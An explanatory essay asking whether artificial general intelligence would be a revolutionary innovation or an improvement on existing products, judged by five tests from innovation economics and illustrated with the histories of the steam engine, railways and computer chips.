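# Would artificial general intelligence be a revolutionary innovation or an improvement on existing products?

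## What makes an innovation incremental or revolutionary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it broadly means an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person, or better on stricter definitions. Several companies are trying to build one, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that it may already have done so. Economists and management scholars have long classified new technologies by how much they differ from old ones. An *incremental* innovation, such as a quieter fan, improves an existing product or process but keeps its working principle and use. A *revolutionary* innovation (researchers more often say "radical") breaks with the past in some respect, though scholars disagree about which respect counts.

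Whether AGI is a revolutionary innovation or an improvement matters mainly for how people prepare. People can forecast an improvement by extending a trend, and they can usually absorb it within their existing rules and habits. A revolutionary change may leave them no time to prepare. OpenAI has held both views of AGI. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from March 2025, the company wrote that it used to expect a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the earlier view, developers can prepare only by rehearsing, which means treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI did this when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. Under the later view, releasing systems early helps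 because developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objects that the meaning of "continuous" progress is unclear. The objection is fair, because progress can be continuous and still be too fast for anyone to react. A useful answer therefore has to specify which trend would break, and by how much.

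### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a lower bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June and revised in November. They define AGI as a system that roughly matches the median person today on most cognitive tasks. Their definition doesn't require autonomy or refer to paid work. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are and lack only generality. They reserve "superintelligence" for something much further off, a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

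*AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes a definition from a 1997 text on international security. The definition requires AGI to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sorted definitions of AGI into three groups. Some people define AGI by its impact on the world, some by the system's inner workings, and most by its behaviour in controlled settings, which in practice means test scores. The three approaches can each give a different answer about the same system, as they did in September 2026.

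On September 3, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the announcement to the definition in OpenAI's charter. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, cites a report that Brockman described AGI more loosely, as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

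Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI had already arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and level of ability separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate.

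The claim was premature if judged by inner workings. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI with Shane Legg in the early 2000s, as wanting a system with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could also learn to solve problems unknown at its creation. Goertzel tried Astra and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

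If impact is the test, nobody could have known on launch day whether Astra was revolutionary. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the charter's definition describes the state of the world and cannot be a property of an AI system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, where an explosion settled whether the Manhattan Project had succeeded. The Astra launch supports them on that point. It gives less support to their larger conclusion that AGI marks no discontinuity, since a change can be enormous even if, like the Industrial Revolution, it has no clear starting date.

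Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, thinks this vagueness makes the word worse than useless in argument, because people who mean entirely different things believe they are discussing the same thing. Some definitions are still better than others for asking whether AGI would be revolutionary. If AGI is defined by its impact, as a system that outperforms people at most paid work, it has a huge effect by definition. Defining it by its inner workings partly assumes a new principle. Defining it by capability leaves open both how large its effect would be and whether it would need a new principle. Morris and colleagues (2023) also prefer capabilities in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, but because what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks. The Google DeepMind report takes its median-human standard from their "Competent AGI" level, and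 that standard is the most useful one here.

### Five ways to be revolutionary

Coccia (2006), in *Classifications of Innovations Survey and Future Directions*, found that scholars use different names for the same kind of innovation and the same name for different kinds. For example, William Abernathy and Kim Clark used "architectural innovation" in 1985 to mean new technology that also opens new markets, the kind that founds an industry. Five years later, Clark and Rebecca Henderson used the term to mean a rearrangement of familiar parts.

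Some scholars use more than two categories. The economist Christopher Freeman and his colleagues, in a scheme that Coccia reviews, placed four on a rising scale. Incremental innovations happen almost continuously, often at the suggestion of engineers and users. No single one has a dramatic effect, but together they matter greatly for productivity. Radical innovations, such as nylon or the contraceptive pill, are discontinuous events, but the economic effect of each is fairly small and local. The third category is clusters of related innovations, such as synthetic materials. The fourth is technological revolutions, such as steam and electric power, which alter costs and production in almost every branch of the economy. "Radical" is only the second of the four levels, which is one reason two people can agree that AGI would be radical but expect quite different futures.

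The criteria amount to five tests: whether an innovation works on a new principle, how far it jumps above the past trend, whether it displaces existing skills, how broadly the economy uses it, and whether it changes the rate of progress itself. An innovation that passes any one of them is revolutionary in that respect.

### New principle

The economist Giovanni Dosi gave the standard account in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). A technological paradigm is a shared model of what a technology is, such as the microprocessor, together with the problems that engineers working on it consider worth solving, such as fitting more computing capacity into less space. A trajectory is the path of improvement within a paradigm. Dosi modelled the idea on the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers mostly solve puzzles within an accepted framework and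 occasionally replace it. By Dosi's account, an innovation is incremental if it solves problems within an existing paradigm and revolutionary if it starts a new one.

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, offer something closer to a procedure for recognising a new paradigm. They divide a product into its components, each of which embodies a core design concept (an electric motor is one concept for turning a fan), and the architecture that links the components into a working whole. An innovation can overturn the core concepts, change the links between components, do both, or do neither.

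| | Core concepts kept | Core concepts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| **Links kept** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analog one in a telephone |
| **Links changed** | Architectural: a portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans | Radical: central air conditioning |

Air conditioning is clearly revolutionary because it does part of a fan's job with compressors and refrigerants, which fan makers never needed to understand. The portable fan is not revolutionary, because its blade, motor and controls work as they do in larger fans, even though its smaller size forces designers to rethink how the parts fit together.

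The result of the test can depend on whether one judges a component or the whole product. Digital dialling is a new principle for the dialling device but a modest change to the telephone. The same ambiguity will come up with AI, where a new training method may sit behind a chat window that looks the same as last year's. Henderson and Clark call their distinctions "matters of degree" and did not intend the grid to sort innovations into four separate boxes. The grid works better for comparing how radical innovations are than for classifying a single one.

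### Jump against trend

Whether or not it uses new principles, a technology may improve through a *discontinuity*, a single step that moves some measure of performance far above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is naturally measured in years of earlier progress, and the research group AI Impacts has used that unit to compare historical cases, including the atomic bomb.

Suppose some measure of performance has doubled every five years for a long time, and then a new product raises it eightfold. That is three doublings, so the product delivers fifteen years of ordinary progress in one step. If it appears a year after the previous record, it is fourteen years ahead of schedule. In a field that doubles every year, an eightfold gain would be only three years of progress. Measuring gains in years of ordinary progress is useful because it accounts for the fact that some technologies routinely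 improve quickly and the people who rely on them plan for it.

It also makes the dispute between OpenAI and its critics more specific. "Continuous" progress could mean that no model is more than a few months ahead of trend, or that no model is more than a decade ahead, and governments and firms would have very different amounts of warning in each case.

The test's result depends on the chosen measure, and with an odd enough measure, almost anything counts as a jump. The test also doesn't identify what caused a jump. A shipyard could pass it by spending enough to build one gigantic vessel on an old plan, even though the vessel would be no more novel than its predecessors.

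### Displaced skills

In *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson consider advances so large that the older technology cannot compete through greater scale, efficiency or better design. They divide these advances by their effect on established firms. Competence-enhancing changes build on what the firms know, while competence-destroying changes demand skills and knowledge that they lack. The Open University's *Disruptive innovation*, part of a course on technology management, illustrates the idea with the move to microcomputers.

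This test often agrees with the new-principle test, since new principles make old knowledge obsolete. Henderson and Clark wrote their article because of the exceptions. Xerox, which had invented the core technologies of plain-paper copying, faced competitors in the mid-1970s whose copiers were much smaller and more reliable but required little new science or engineering. Xerox took almost eight years of false starts to bring out a competitive machine, and lost half its market share in that time. Its knowledge of how the parts of a copier should fit together had become worthless. That knowledge was harder to see and replace than knowledge of the parts, because it was built into the company's routines and into who talked to whom.

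So an innovation that rests on no new principle can still do serious damage to existing skills. It should also be possible for a new principle to leave the old experts in demand. The skills test needs some adapting for AI, because Tushman and Anderson wrote about the competence of firms, whereas most people who worry about AGI have in mind the competence of workers. A law firm could profit greatly from a system that makes half its lawyers' training redundant, so any judgment about displaced skills has to specify whether they are the firm's or the workers'.

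### Breadth of use

Some technologies matter because they turn up everywhere. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the concept of a *general-purpose technology* in 1995 for technologies of this sort, with steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors as examples. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in OpenAI's model names.) Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, set out three marks by which to recognise one:

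- It has wide scope for technical improvement and keeps improving, as electricity and computing did.
- It has uses across a wide range of products and processes. Nuclear power and the brain-scanning method fMRI are important technologies that lack this mark.
- It complements other technologies and prompts further invention in the fields that use it, as electricity did when it transformed one production process after another.

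Hötte and colleagues then looked for these marks in US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. To measure range of use, they calculated what share of the later patents citing AI patents came from each technical field, leaving out citations from within the same field. They squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from one. The resulting index is 0 if all the citations come from one field, 0.75 if they come equally from four, and approaches 1 as they spread more widely. They measured improvement over time by growth in the number of patents, and complementarity by the variety of technical classes that patent offices assign to AI inventions.

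Deciding which patents are about AI was hard, so the team tried four methods, from a simple keyword search to the US patent office's machine-learning classifier. All four agreed on just 1.36% of the 735,565 patents that at least one of them picked out. Yet every method produced a set of patents with all three marks, so the finding does not depend on any particular view of what AI is. But patents only record what engineers have invented, and *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use, can come decades later.

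AI may therefore pass the breadth test even without AGI. It is unclear whether AGI would add breadth that narrower systems cannot supply, or arrive in an economy that already uses AI nearly everywhere.

### Change in the rate of progress

A jump raises a measure of performance once, after which progress may continue at its old pace. A change in the rate of progress is different in kind because it makes the trend permanently steeper. If a quantity grows by 1% a year, a one-off doubling puts it about seventy years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, permanently. Raising the growth rate to 3% a year instead has a smaller effect at first, but it overtakes the one-off doubling after about thirty-five years, and the gap keeps widening.

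In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) built a scale with such a shift at the top. They wanted to replace "AGI" with a term that refers to consequences, since AI could change society drastically without resembling a human mind. Every level of their scale requires practically irreversible change, which they define as change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and extreme the change is.

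*Narrowly transformative* AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. *Transformative* AI would affect most of the important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *Radically transformative* AI would change the long-run trend in human progress and well-being. The only precedents for this are the agricultural revolution, which turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilisations, and the Industrial Revolution. A graph of world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years shows both turning sharply upward at the Industrial Revolution, with no comparable change from any other technology.

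The speed of that turn is easy to overestimate. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%, and was remarkable because it continued for decades without stopping. They also observe that the internet barely affected growth. An innovation can be indispensable to modern life and still fail this test, which is the hardest of the five.

No single product may be able to pass this test. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that one technology alone has ever caused change on this scale. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but historians dispute how much it contributed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might be an exception because it is more a method for producing many technologies, from language processing to robotics, than a single technology. The more direct reason to apply the test to AGI is *recursive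 self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The same two authors leave open whether a radical advance could produce the highest level of change without first visibly passing through the lower levels. If it could, people might not get smaller transformations as a warning. Genewein and colleagues, writing with several more years of evidence, doubt that AGI would bring a single transformative step and think a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be the better picture. Such a series would be more gradual than an overnight break but would still radically change the rate of progress, so it would not fit a simple division between incremental and revolutionary innovation.

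### Why disruption is a separate matter

The best-known term in this area is *disruptive innovation*. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard scholar who made it famous, used it for an innovation that starts with customers whom established firms neglect, at the cheap end of a market or in a new one, and improves until it displaces those firms. He distinguished this from a sustaining innovation, which improves a product for customers whom those firms already serve. People often use the term more broadly, as a synonym for revolutionary innovation, and Christensen and colleagues (2018) complained in the *Journal of Management Studies* that the theory's core concepts "remain widely misunderstood".

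The early car used a new principle, replacing the horse with an engine, but it was not disruptive at first. The first cars were expensive luxuries that sold in small numbers and left the trade in horse-drawn vehicles more or less untouched. Disruption came with Ford's Model T, which mass production made cheap enough for ordinary buyers, long after the petrol engine had stopped being new. Sony's transistor radio was disruptive without relying on a new principle. It helped a small company enter the American market at RCA's expense, even though Sony built it for years with technology licensed from RCA, as Henderson and Clark recount.

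Disruption concerns which firms win and where in the market they start. OpenAI offered Astra to the people and businesses already paying for ChatGPT, which is how companies usually introduce a sustaining innovation. That is irrelevant to whether the model is a new kind of technology. An AGI could transform the economy while making today's largest technology companies even larger.

The five tests are also independent. Nuclear weapons irreversibly changed relations between the great powers but have few uses outside them. Electricity is used almost everywhere, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place it one level below the Industrial Revolution. Both can be called revolutionary, but for almost entirely different reasons. Each case, from the steam engine to AI that does AI research, must therefore be judged separately on all five tests.

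## The steam engine and the railway

In *The Theory of Economic Development*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter (1934) wrote that however many mail coaches you add, "you will never get a railway thereby". He reserved the word "development" for changes like this, which no series of small steps could produce. Businesses mostly adapt in small steps, and Schumpeter accepted that enough of them could turn a little shop into a great department store. Even a large change is therefore not development in his sense if a continuous path leads from the old product to the new one.

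Schumpeter described production as combining materials and forces, and development as carrying out *new combinations* of them. He listed five kinds: a new good (or a new quality of an old one), a new method of production, a new market, a new source of raw materials, and a new organisation of an industry, such as creating or breaking up a monopoly. A new method does not have to depend on a scientific discovery, and some new combinations involve no new technology at all, so his idea is much broader than the new-principle test.

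New combinations usually come from new firms that start up beside the old ones. Schumpeter wrote that the owners of stagecoaches do not generally build railways. Merchants and mill owners promoted the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first major line, which opened in 1830. Newcomers have no income yet from the business they are entering, so they have to borrow, and they use the money to outbid existing firms for labour and materials. Railways did this on a large scale, and by 1855 their capital stock equalled 30% of Britain's annual output, according to Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). Schumpeter expected newcomers to matter less as large companies grew and carried out such projects themselves.

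He also conceded that every development rests on earlier ones, and left that history out to make the break clearer. But the history matters here, because the railway developed from a pump for draining mines as well as from the coach.

### From mine pump to locomotive

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump without a piston in 1698. Steam filled a closed vessel and condensed when cold water was poured over the outside, creating a partial vacuum that sucked water up from below. Fresh steam then pushed the water further up a pipe. The pump wasted huge amounts of coal because its steam touched cold water directly.

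In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, tilting a beam that worked a pump. Getting work out of a vacuum was a new principle, and nobody would have reached it by building better water wheels. The engine also owed something to recent science. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper for the economics prize, says that new insights into vacuums and air pressure helped people improve the steam engine.

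Newcomen's engine still wasted a great deal of coal, because the cold jet chilled the cylinder on every stroke and the next charge of steam had to warm it again. In 1769 James Watt patented a way to condense the steam in a separate, cold vessel. The cylinder could then stay hot, and coal consumption fell by more than half. Because the engine still got its force from a vacuum, Watt's condenser was closer to an architectural innovation than a radical one, in Henderson and Clark's terms. In the 1780s Watt also built engines that turned a shaft. These did little for fuel efficiency but opened up a much larger use for steam, driving mill machinery directly.

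The force on the piston of an engine that works by vacuum is limited to atmospheric pressure, about fifteen pounds per square inch. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick and others overcame this limit by using high-pressure steam to push the piston. Such an engine didn't need a condenser or a huge cylinder, so it could be small enough to move under its own power. In 1804 one of Trevithick's engines hauled iron along a tramway in South Wales, but its weight kept breaking the cast-iron track.

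Crafts gives these figures for coal consumption:

| Engine | Coal per horsepower per hour | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, before Watt | 30 lb | Atmosphere pushes a piston into a vacuum |
| Watt | 12.5 lb | Separate condenser, same principle |
| High pressure, mid-19th century | 5 lb | Steam pressure does more of the pushing |
| Very high pressure, early 20th century | 2 lb | Same principle, higher pressure |

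Each of the three steps after Newcomen's engine cut coal use by about 60%. Watt's condenser kept Newcomen's operating principle, the move to high pressure replaced it, and the later rise in pressure was a simple improvement. The coal figures alone therefore don't show which step made the locomotive possible.

Mills were slow to adopt high-pressure steam. Arthur Woolf pioneered it in the tin mines of Cornwall in the early nineteenth century, because coal there was very expensive, and by the early 1830s Cornish engineers were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power above all, so they stayed with low pressure until a better boiler, introduced in the early 1840s, made the change worthwhile. After 1850, advances in the theory of heat finally explained why high pressure saved coal.

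### Macroinventions and microinventions

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, uses the term *macroinventions* for breakthroughs like Newcomen's engine. In *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997), he describes pathbreaking inventions as ones that let people do something previously impossible, such as fly or prevent infectious disease. *Microinventions* are the small improvements and cost savings that make a breakthrough worth using. Without a stream of them, according to Econlib's summary of Mokyr's view, a macroinvention may have little effect. The car, for example, needed rubber tyres and many other additions before it could transform transport.

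Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. In 1760, nearly fifty years after the engine appeared, Britain had about 5,000 horsepower of steam power and 70,000 of water power. Steam did not match water until 1830, partly because water power kept growing.

Earlier breakthroughs did even less for the economy. According to the Nobel Prize paper, heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press had no noticeable effect on long-run growth in England or Sweden between 1300 and 1700. Mokyr argues that people knew such things worked but not why, which made it hard to build on them. Inventors who don't know why something works also don't know what won't work, so they can waste time on impossible projects such as perpetual motion machines.

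A series of microinventions can also open up new uses. The first continuous steam crossing of the Atlantic took place in 1838, but steamships of the time burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and the coal took up cargo space. Consumption halved by the early 1850s and halved again by 1870, when the longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, helped by cheap steel for lighter hulls, steamships could profitably sail from Britain to California and the Far East. Each route had a *threshold*, a level of performance at which a small further gain makes a new use possible, so the first ship to sail a route profitably might have been only slightly more efficient than the last unprofitable one.

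### How much steam added to growth

Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He used growth accounting, which separates the effect of having more equipment from the effect of having better equipment. He calculated the first effect by multiplying the growth in steam power per worker by steam equipment's share of national income. He calculated the second by working out how much cheaper steam power had become and expressing the saving as a share of national output.

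Between 1870 and 1910, the horsepower of stationary steam engines per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from the engines made up 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 after adjusting for inflation. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved about £38 million a year by 1910, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, the saving adds another 0.05 percentage points a year, for a total of 0.14.

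Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the percentage points that each added per year to growth in output per worker:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

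Steam had almost no economic effect during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. Its strongest effect began about eighty years after Watt's patent and nearly 140 years after Newcomen's engine. Electricity, by comparison, took about forty years to have its main effect in America. The price of steam power explains much of the delay. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire mill cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870.

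Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that even at its peak, between 1831 and 1873, steam supplied only roughly a quarter of the growth in output per worker, which averaged about 1.15% a year. Most of steam's contribution in those years came from railways, so a new use for the engine mattered more than cheaper power in factories.

These estimates could be too high. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that extra equipment should not count, because investors would have earned a normal return on something else without steam. Leaving it out cuts the 1850–1870 figure to 0.21. The estimates could also be too low, because they omit *spillovers*, the gains that other industries got from steam without paying for them. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because Manchester and Birmingham had already grown up around canals and inventors had developed the main advances in textile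 machinery for other sources of power. He allows that they may have been much larger later. Growth accounting also omits the way steam helped bring about other kinds of engine and the science of thermodynamics, which Mokyr considers perhaps its most important effect.

### Could improvement alone have led to the railway?

This history can be read as showing that a series of improvements can have a revolutionary result even though no single improvement looks revolutionary. Watt's condenser saved coal, and the Lancashire boiler improved on earlier boilers. A mill owner in 1830 had seen no fall in the cost of steam for thirty years and had little reason to expect it to reorganise the country's transport soon. The steamship is the best evidence for this reading, since its range grew with its fuel efficiency until it could cross the world.

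The locomotive is harder to describe as an improvement on an existing product. It joined a high-pressure engine to iron rails, which mines and ironworks already used for horse-drawn wagons, and no ordinary maker of coaches or pumps was working towards that combination. Mine owners wanted cheap pumping, so they cared about coal per horsepower, whereas a locomotive needs a lot of power for its weight. Someone who had extended the trend in coal consumption from 1769 could have roughly predicted the efficiency of engines in 1850 without foreseeing the railway.

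The railway still drew on earlier technology. Trevithick built engines for mines and knew the tramways that served them, so putting an engine on a tramway was a fairly small step for him. Making the railway profitable took more than twenty further years of work on rails, boilers and engines. Schumpeter's claim is true of coaches, but it is much weaker if one starts from mine engines and tramways. Anyone who calls an innovation an improvement on an existing product therefore has to specify which product. This applies to AGI too, since today's chatbots are only one possible starting point.

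### Steam on the five tests

Newcomen's use of a vacuum and the later use of high-pressure steam both pass the new-principle test. Watt's condenser does not, although it is the most famous step in the steam engine's development.

Whether steam jumped ahead of trend depends on the measure. Between 1800 and 1870, the cost of steam power stayed roughly level for a long time and then fell steadily, with no sudden drop. Watt's saving in coal looks like a much larger jump, equal to about 75 years of progress at the pace of the following eighty years. The test strictly calls for the pace before Watt, which may have been different. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway roughly halved the journey time by coach. Coaches had already become much faster over the previous half-century as roads improved, so the railway was decades ahead of trend but probably not centuries.

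Railways displaced the skills of coach proprietors and drivers but greatly benefited mine engineers. George Stephenson, who built the Liverpool and Manchester line, had learned his trade by tending colliery engines. Mokyr finds no evidence that the British economy as a whole suffered long-term unemployment in the nineteenth century.

Steam also passes the breadth test, but it did so late. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

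Steam on its own fails the test of rate of progress, because its contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year and then declined. Mokyr thinks that if the steam engine had been the only invention of its time, the Industrial Revolution would have petered out, as earlier bursts of invention had. But Britain did move to permanently faster growth, and in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004) Crafts attributes the whole acceleration in output per worker to technological change, which included many inventions besides steam.

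## Computer chips: fifty years of improving one product

The steam engine had to change its working principle before it could pull a train. The computer chip is a better example of how far improvement alone can go, because for half a century its makers' main goal was to fit more components onto a piece of silicon.

Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained the economics of chips in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of electronic components made together on one piece of silicon. Adding components to a chip lowered the cost of each one, until defects spoiled too many chips. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on only five data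 points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version of Moore's law that most people know.

Fifty years at that pace is 25 doublings, and 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million. Real chips came close. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Apple's M1 Max, from 2021, has 57 billion, or about 25 million times as many.

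### Uses that the first buyers never asked for

In 1965 the main customers for chips were the armed forces, the Apollo moon programme and computer makers, none of which was asking for home computers or mobile phones. The armed forces wanted small, light, reliable circuits and could afford them. Moore recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) that most people thought nobody else could.

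Moore nevertheless predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and "personal portable communications equipment". He expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth within five years, and he thought about what people would do with electronics that cheap. People could not have foreseen the railway in the same way from the coal consumption of mine engines, but a home computer mostly needed a lot of components at a low price, which Moore was already measuring. Whether people can foresee the new uses of an improving product seems to depend on whether they are tracking the quantity those uses require.

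His foresight had limits, of course. The article contains nothing about machines that learn.

### What an improvement takes for granted

Calling a new product an improvement on an old one assumes that there is already a measure on which the new product scores higher, that users already want more of what it measures, and that they have the complementary equipment the product needs to be useful. A denser chip for a 1965 computer met all three conditions, but the electronic wristwatch did not. Moore remarked that it lacked only a display.

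Progress is easier to forecast when a product has an established measure of performance, because people can extend the past trend. Chip companies used Moore's law to plan factories years ahead. Progress is also quicker to absorb when the product already has customers, who can replace the old version with the better one without retraining anyone or rebuilding anything. The management scholars Abernathy and Clark called this "regular" innovation and, as Coccia recounts, observed that it entrenches a firm's existing skills and customer relationships.

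However, such progress is limited to what the metric measures. The number of components on a chip doesn't show whether anyone has written useful software for it, and increasing that number would not have produced the display that Moore's wristwatch needed.

Christopher Freeman and his colleagues, whose four-level scale of innovations appeared earlier, used input-output tables to explain how an improvement differs from a radical innovation. These tables record how much each industry buys from every other industry. An improvement changes the numbers in the table, while a radical innovation, strictly speaking, needs a new row and column because nobody bought or sold the product before. Statisticians add these only for the most important innovations and after long delays, so official figures are a poor way to detect a revolution that has just begun.

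Suppose every new product since 1800 had only improved an existing one. The table would still have rows for coaches, candles and letters, but none for anaesthetics or radio. People could be far richer than they were in 1800 and have excellent versions of the products that existed then, but they still couldn't do anything that was impossible at the time.

An economy is unlikely to stay in that condition, because some products, such as chips, are components of others. A large enough improvement in chips makes new products possible, and these do need new rows. A better candle has few such effects because few products are made from candles. The same 25-million-fold gain was therefore an improvement to an existing product for the chip industry, but it allowed many of the industry's customers to make new products. AI models are more like chips than candles in this respect, since other companies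 build products on them. So even if AGI is "just" a better model, how much it would change for everyone else remains an open question.

### Two models of growth

Economists have two standard ways to describe growth through innovation, and they correspond closely to better products and new kinds of product.

In a *quality-ladder* model, the list of products never changes. Each innovation multiplies the quality of one product by some factor *s* greater than 1, so that

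quality after *n* steps = starting quality × *s*ⁿ

If a product improves in *a* steps a year, and each step multiplies its quality by *s*, its quality grows at a rate of about *a* × ln *s*. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published the best-known version of this model in 1992. In their version, as VoxEU (2025) explains, the firm with the better product drives out the firm with the older one, and growth continues even though every innovator knows that another will eventually displace it. In theory, then, improvement alone can sustain growth indefinitely.

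In a *variety* model, which Paul Romer introduced in 1990, quality stays the same and inventors add new kinds of product. With *M* kinds and a fixed number of workers,

productivity is proportional to *M*^(1/(σ−1))

The Greek letter σ (sigma) measures how easily buyers can substitute one kind of product for another. If σ is 4, doubling the number of kinds raises productivity by only 26%, because the new kinds mostly do what the old ones already did. If σ is 2, the same doubling raises productivity by 100%, because the old kinds are poor substitutes for the new ones.

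Both models depend on a property of ideas that Romer emphasised. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates it with a car factory. A company that builds a second factory must pay for new workers and machines, but it can reuse its car design and assembly-line method at no extra cost.

### How much growth comes from improvement

Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) combined the two models in *How Destructive is Innovation?* to estimate how much each kind of innovation contributes. Nobody has a list of every product in the American economy, so they inferred these contributions from employment data. The data cover nearly all private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013, with more than five million firms by the last decade of that period.

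Different kinds of innovation show up differently in such data. A firm that improves its own product gains some customers and grows a little. With σ at 4, the value Garcia-Macia and colleagues use, a 7.5% gain in quality raises employment by about a quarter compared with a firm that doesn't improve its product. *Creative destruction*, in which one firm improves on another firm's product, causes much bigger changes, because the winner may double in size and the loser may close. New kinds of product add to the total number of products. The team simulated an economy with all three kinds of innovation and adjusted it until it came close to ten statistics from the real one, including the rates at which firms created and destroyed jobs and the share of workers at young firms.

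They attributed productivity growth to the three sources as follows:

| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| New kinds of product | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

In the first decade, practically every product improved once in five years, by 7.5% on average. These small improvements added up to about 1.45% a year, out of total productivity growth of 1.66%.

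In this model, creative destruction also means improving an existing product, but a different firm does it. The top two rows together show that better versions of existing products accounted for 87% of growth in the first decade and 95% in the last. If these figures are taken at face value, the economy is already close to one in which new products only improve old ones.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this estimate. The team could not observe new kinds of product directly, so they inferred them from growth in total employment. Average firm size hardly changed, so more jobs meant more firms, and in the model more firms meant more products. In the decade when smartphones and social media spread, the estimated contribution of new kinds fell to 4.6% because employment grew by only 0.5% a year. That slow growth could easily have had nothing to do with how novel the products were.

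The study's categories are also too broad to separate an improvement from a radical innovation that takes over the job of an older product. In slides for a 2017 talk, Garcia-Macia and colleagues listed Apple's victory over Nokia and BlackBerry as creative destruction, which treats the first iPhone as a better phone. They also listed Uber as creative destruction of taxis and Google as creative destruction of newspapers. By that standard, the railway was creative destruction of the stagecoach. Most of the radical innovations in earlier sections also took over an older product's job.

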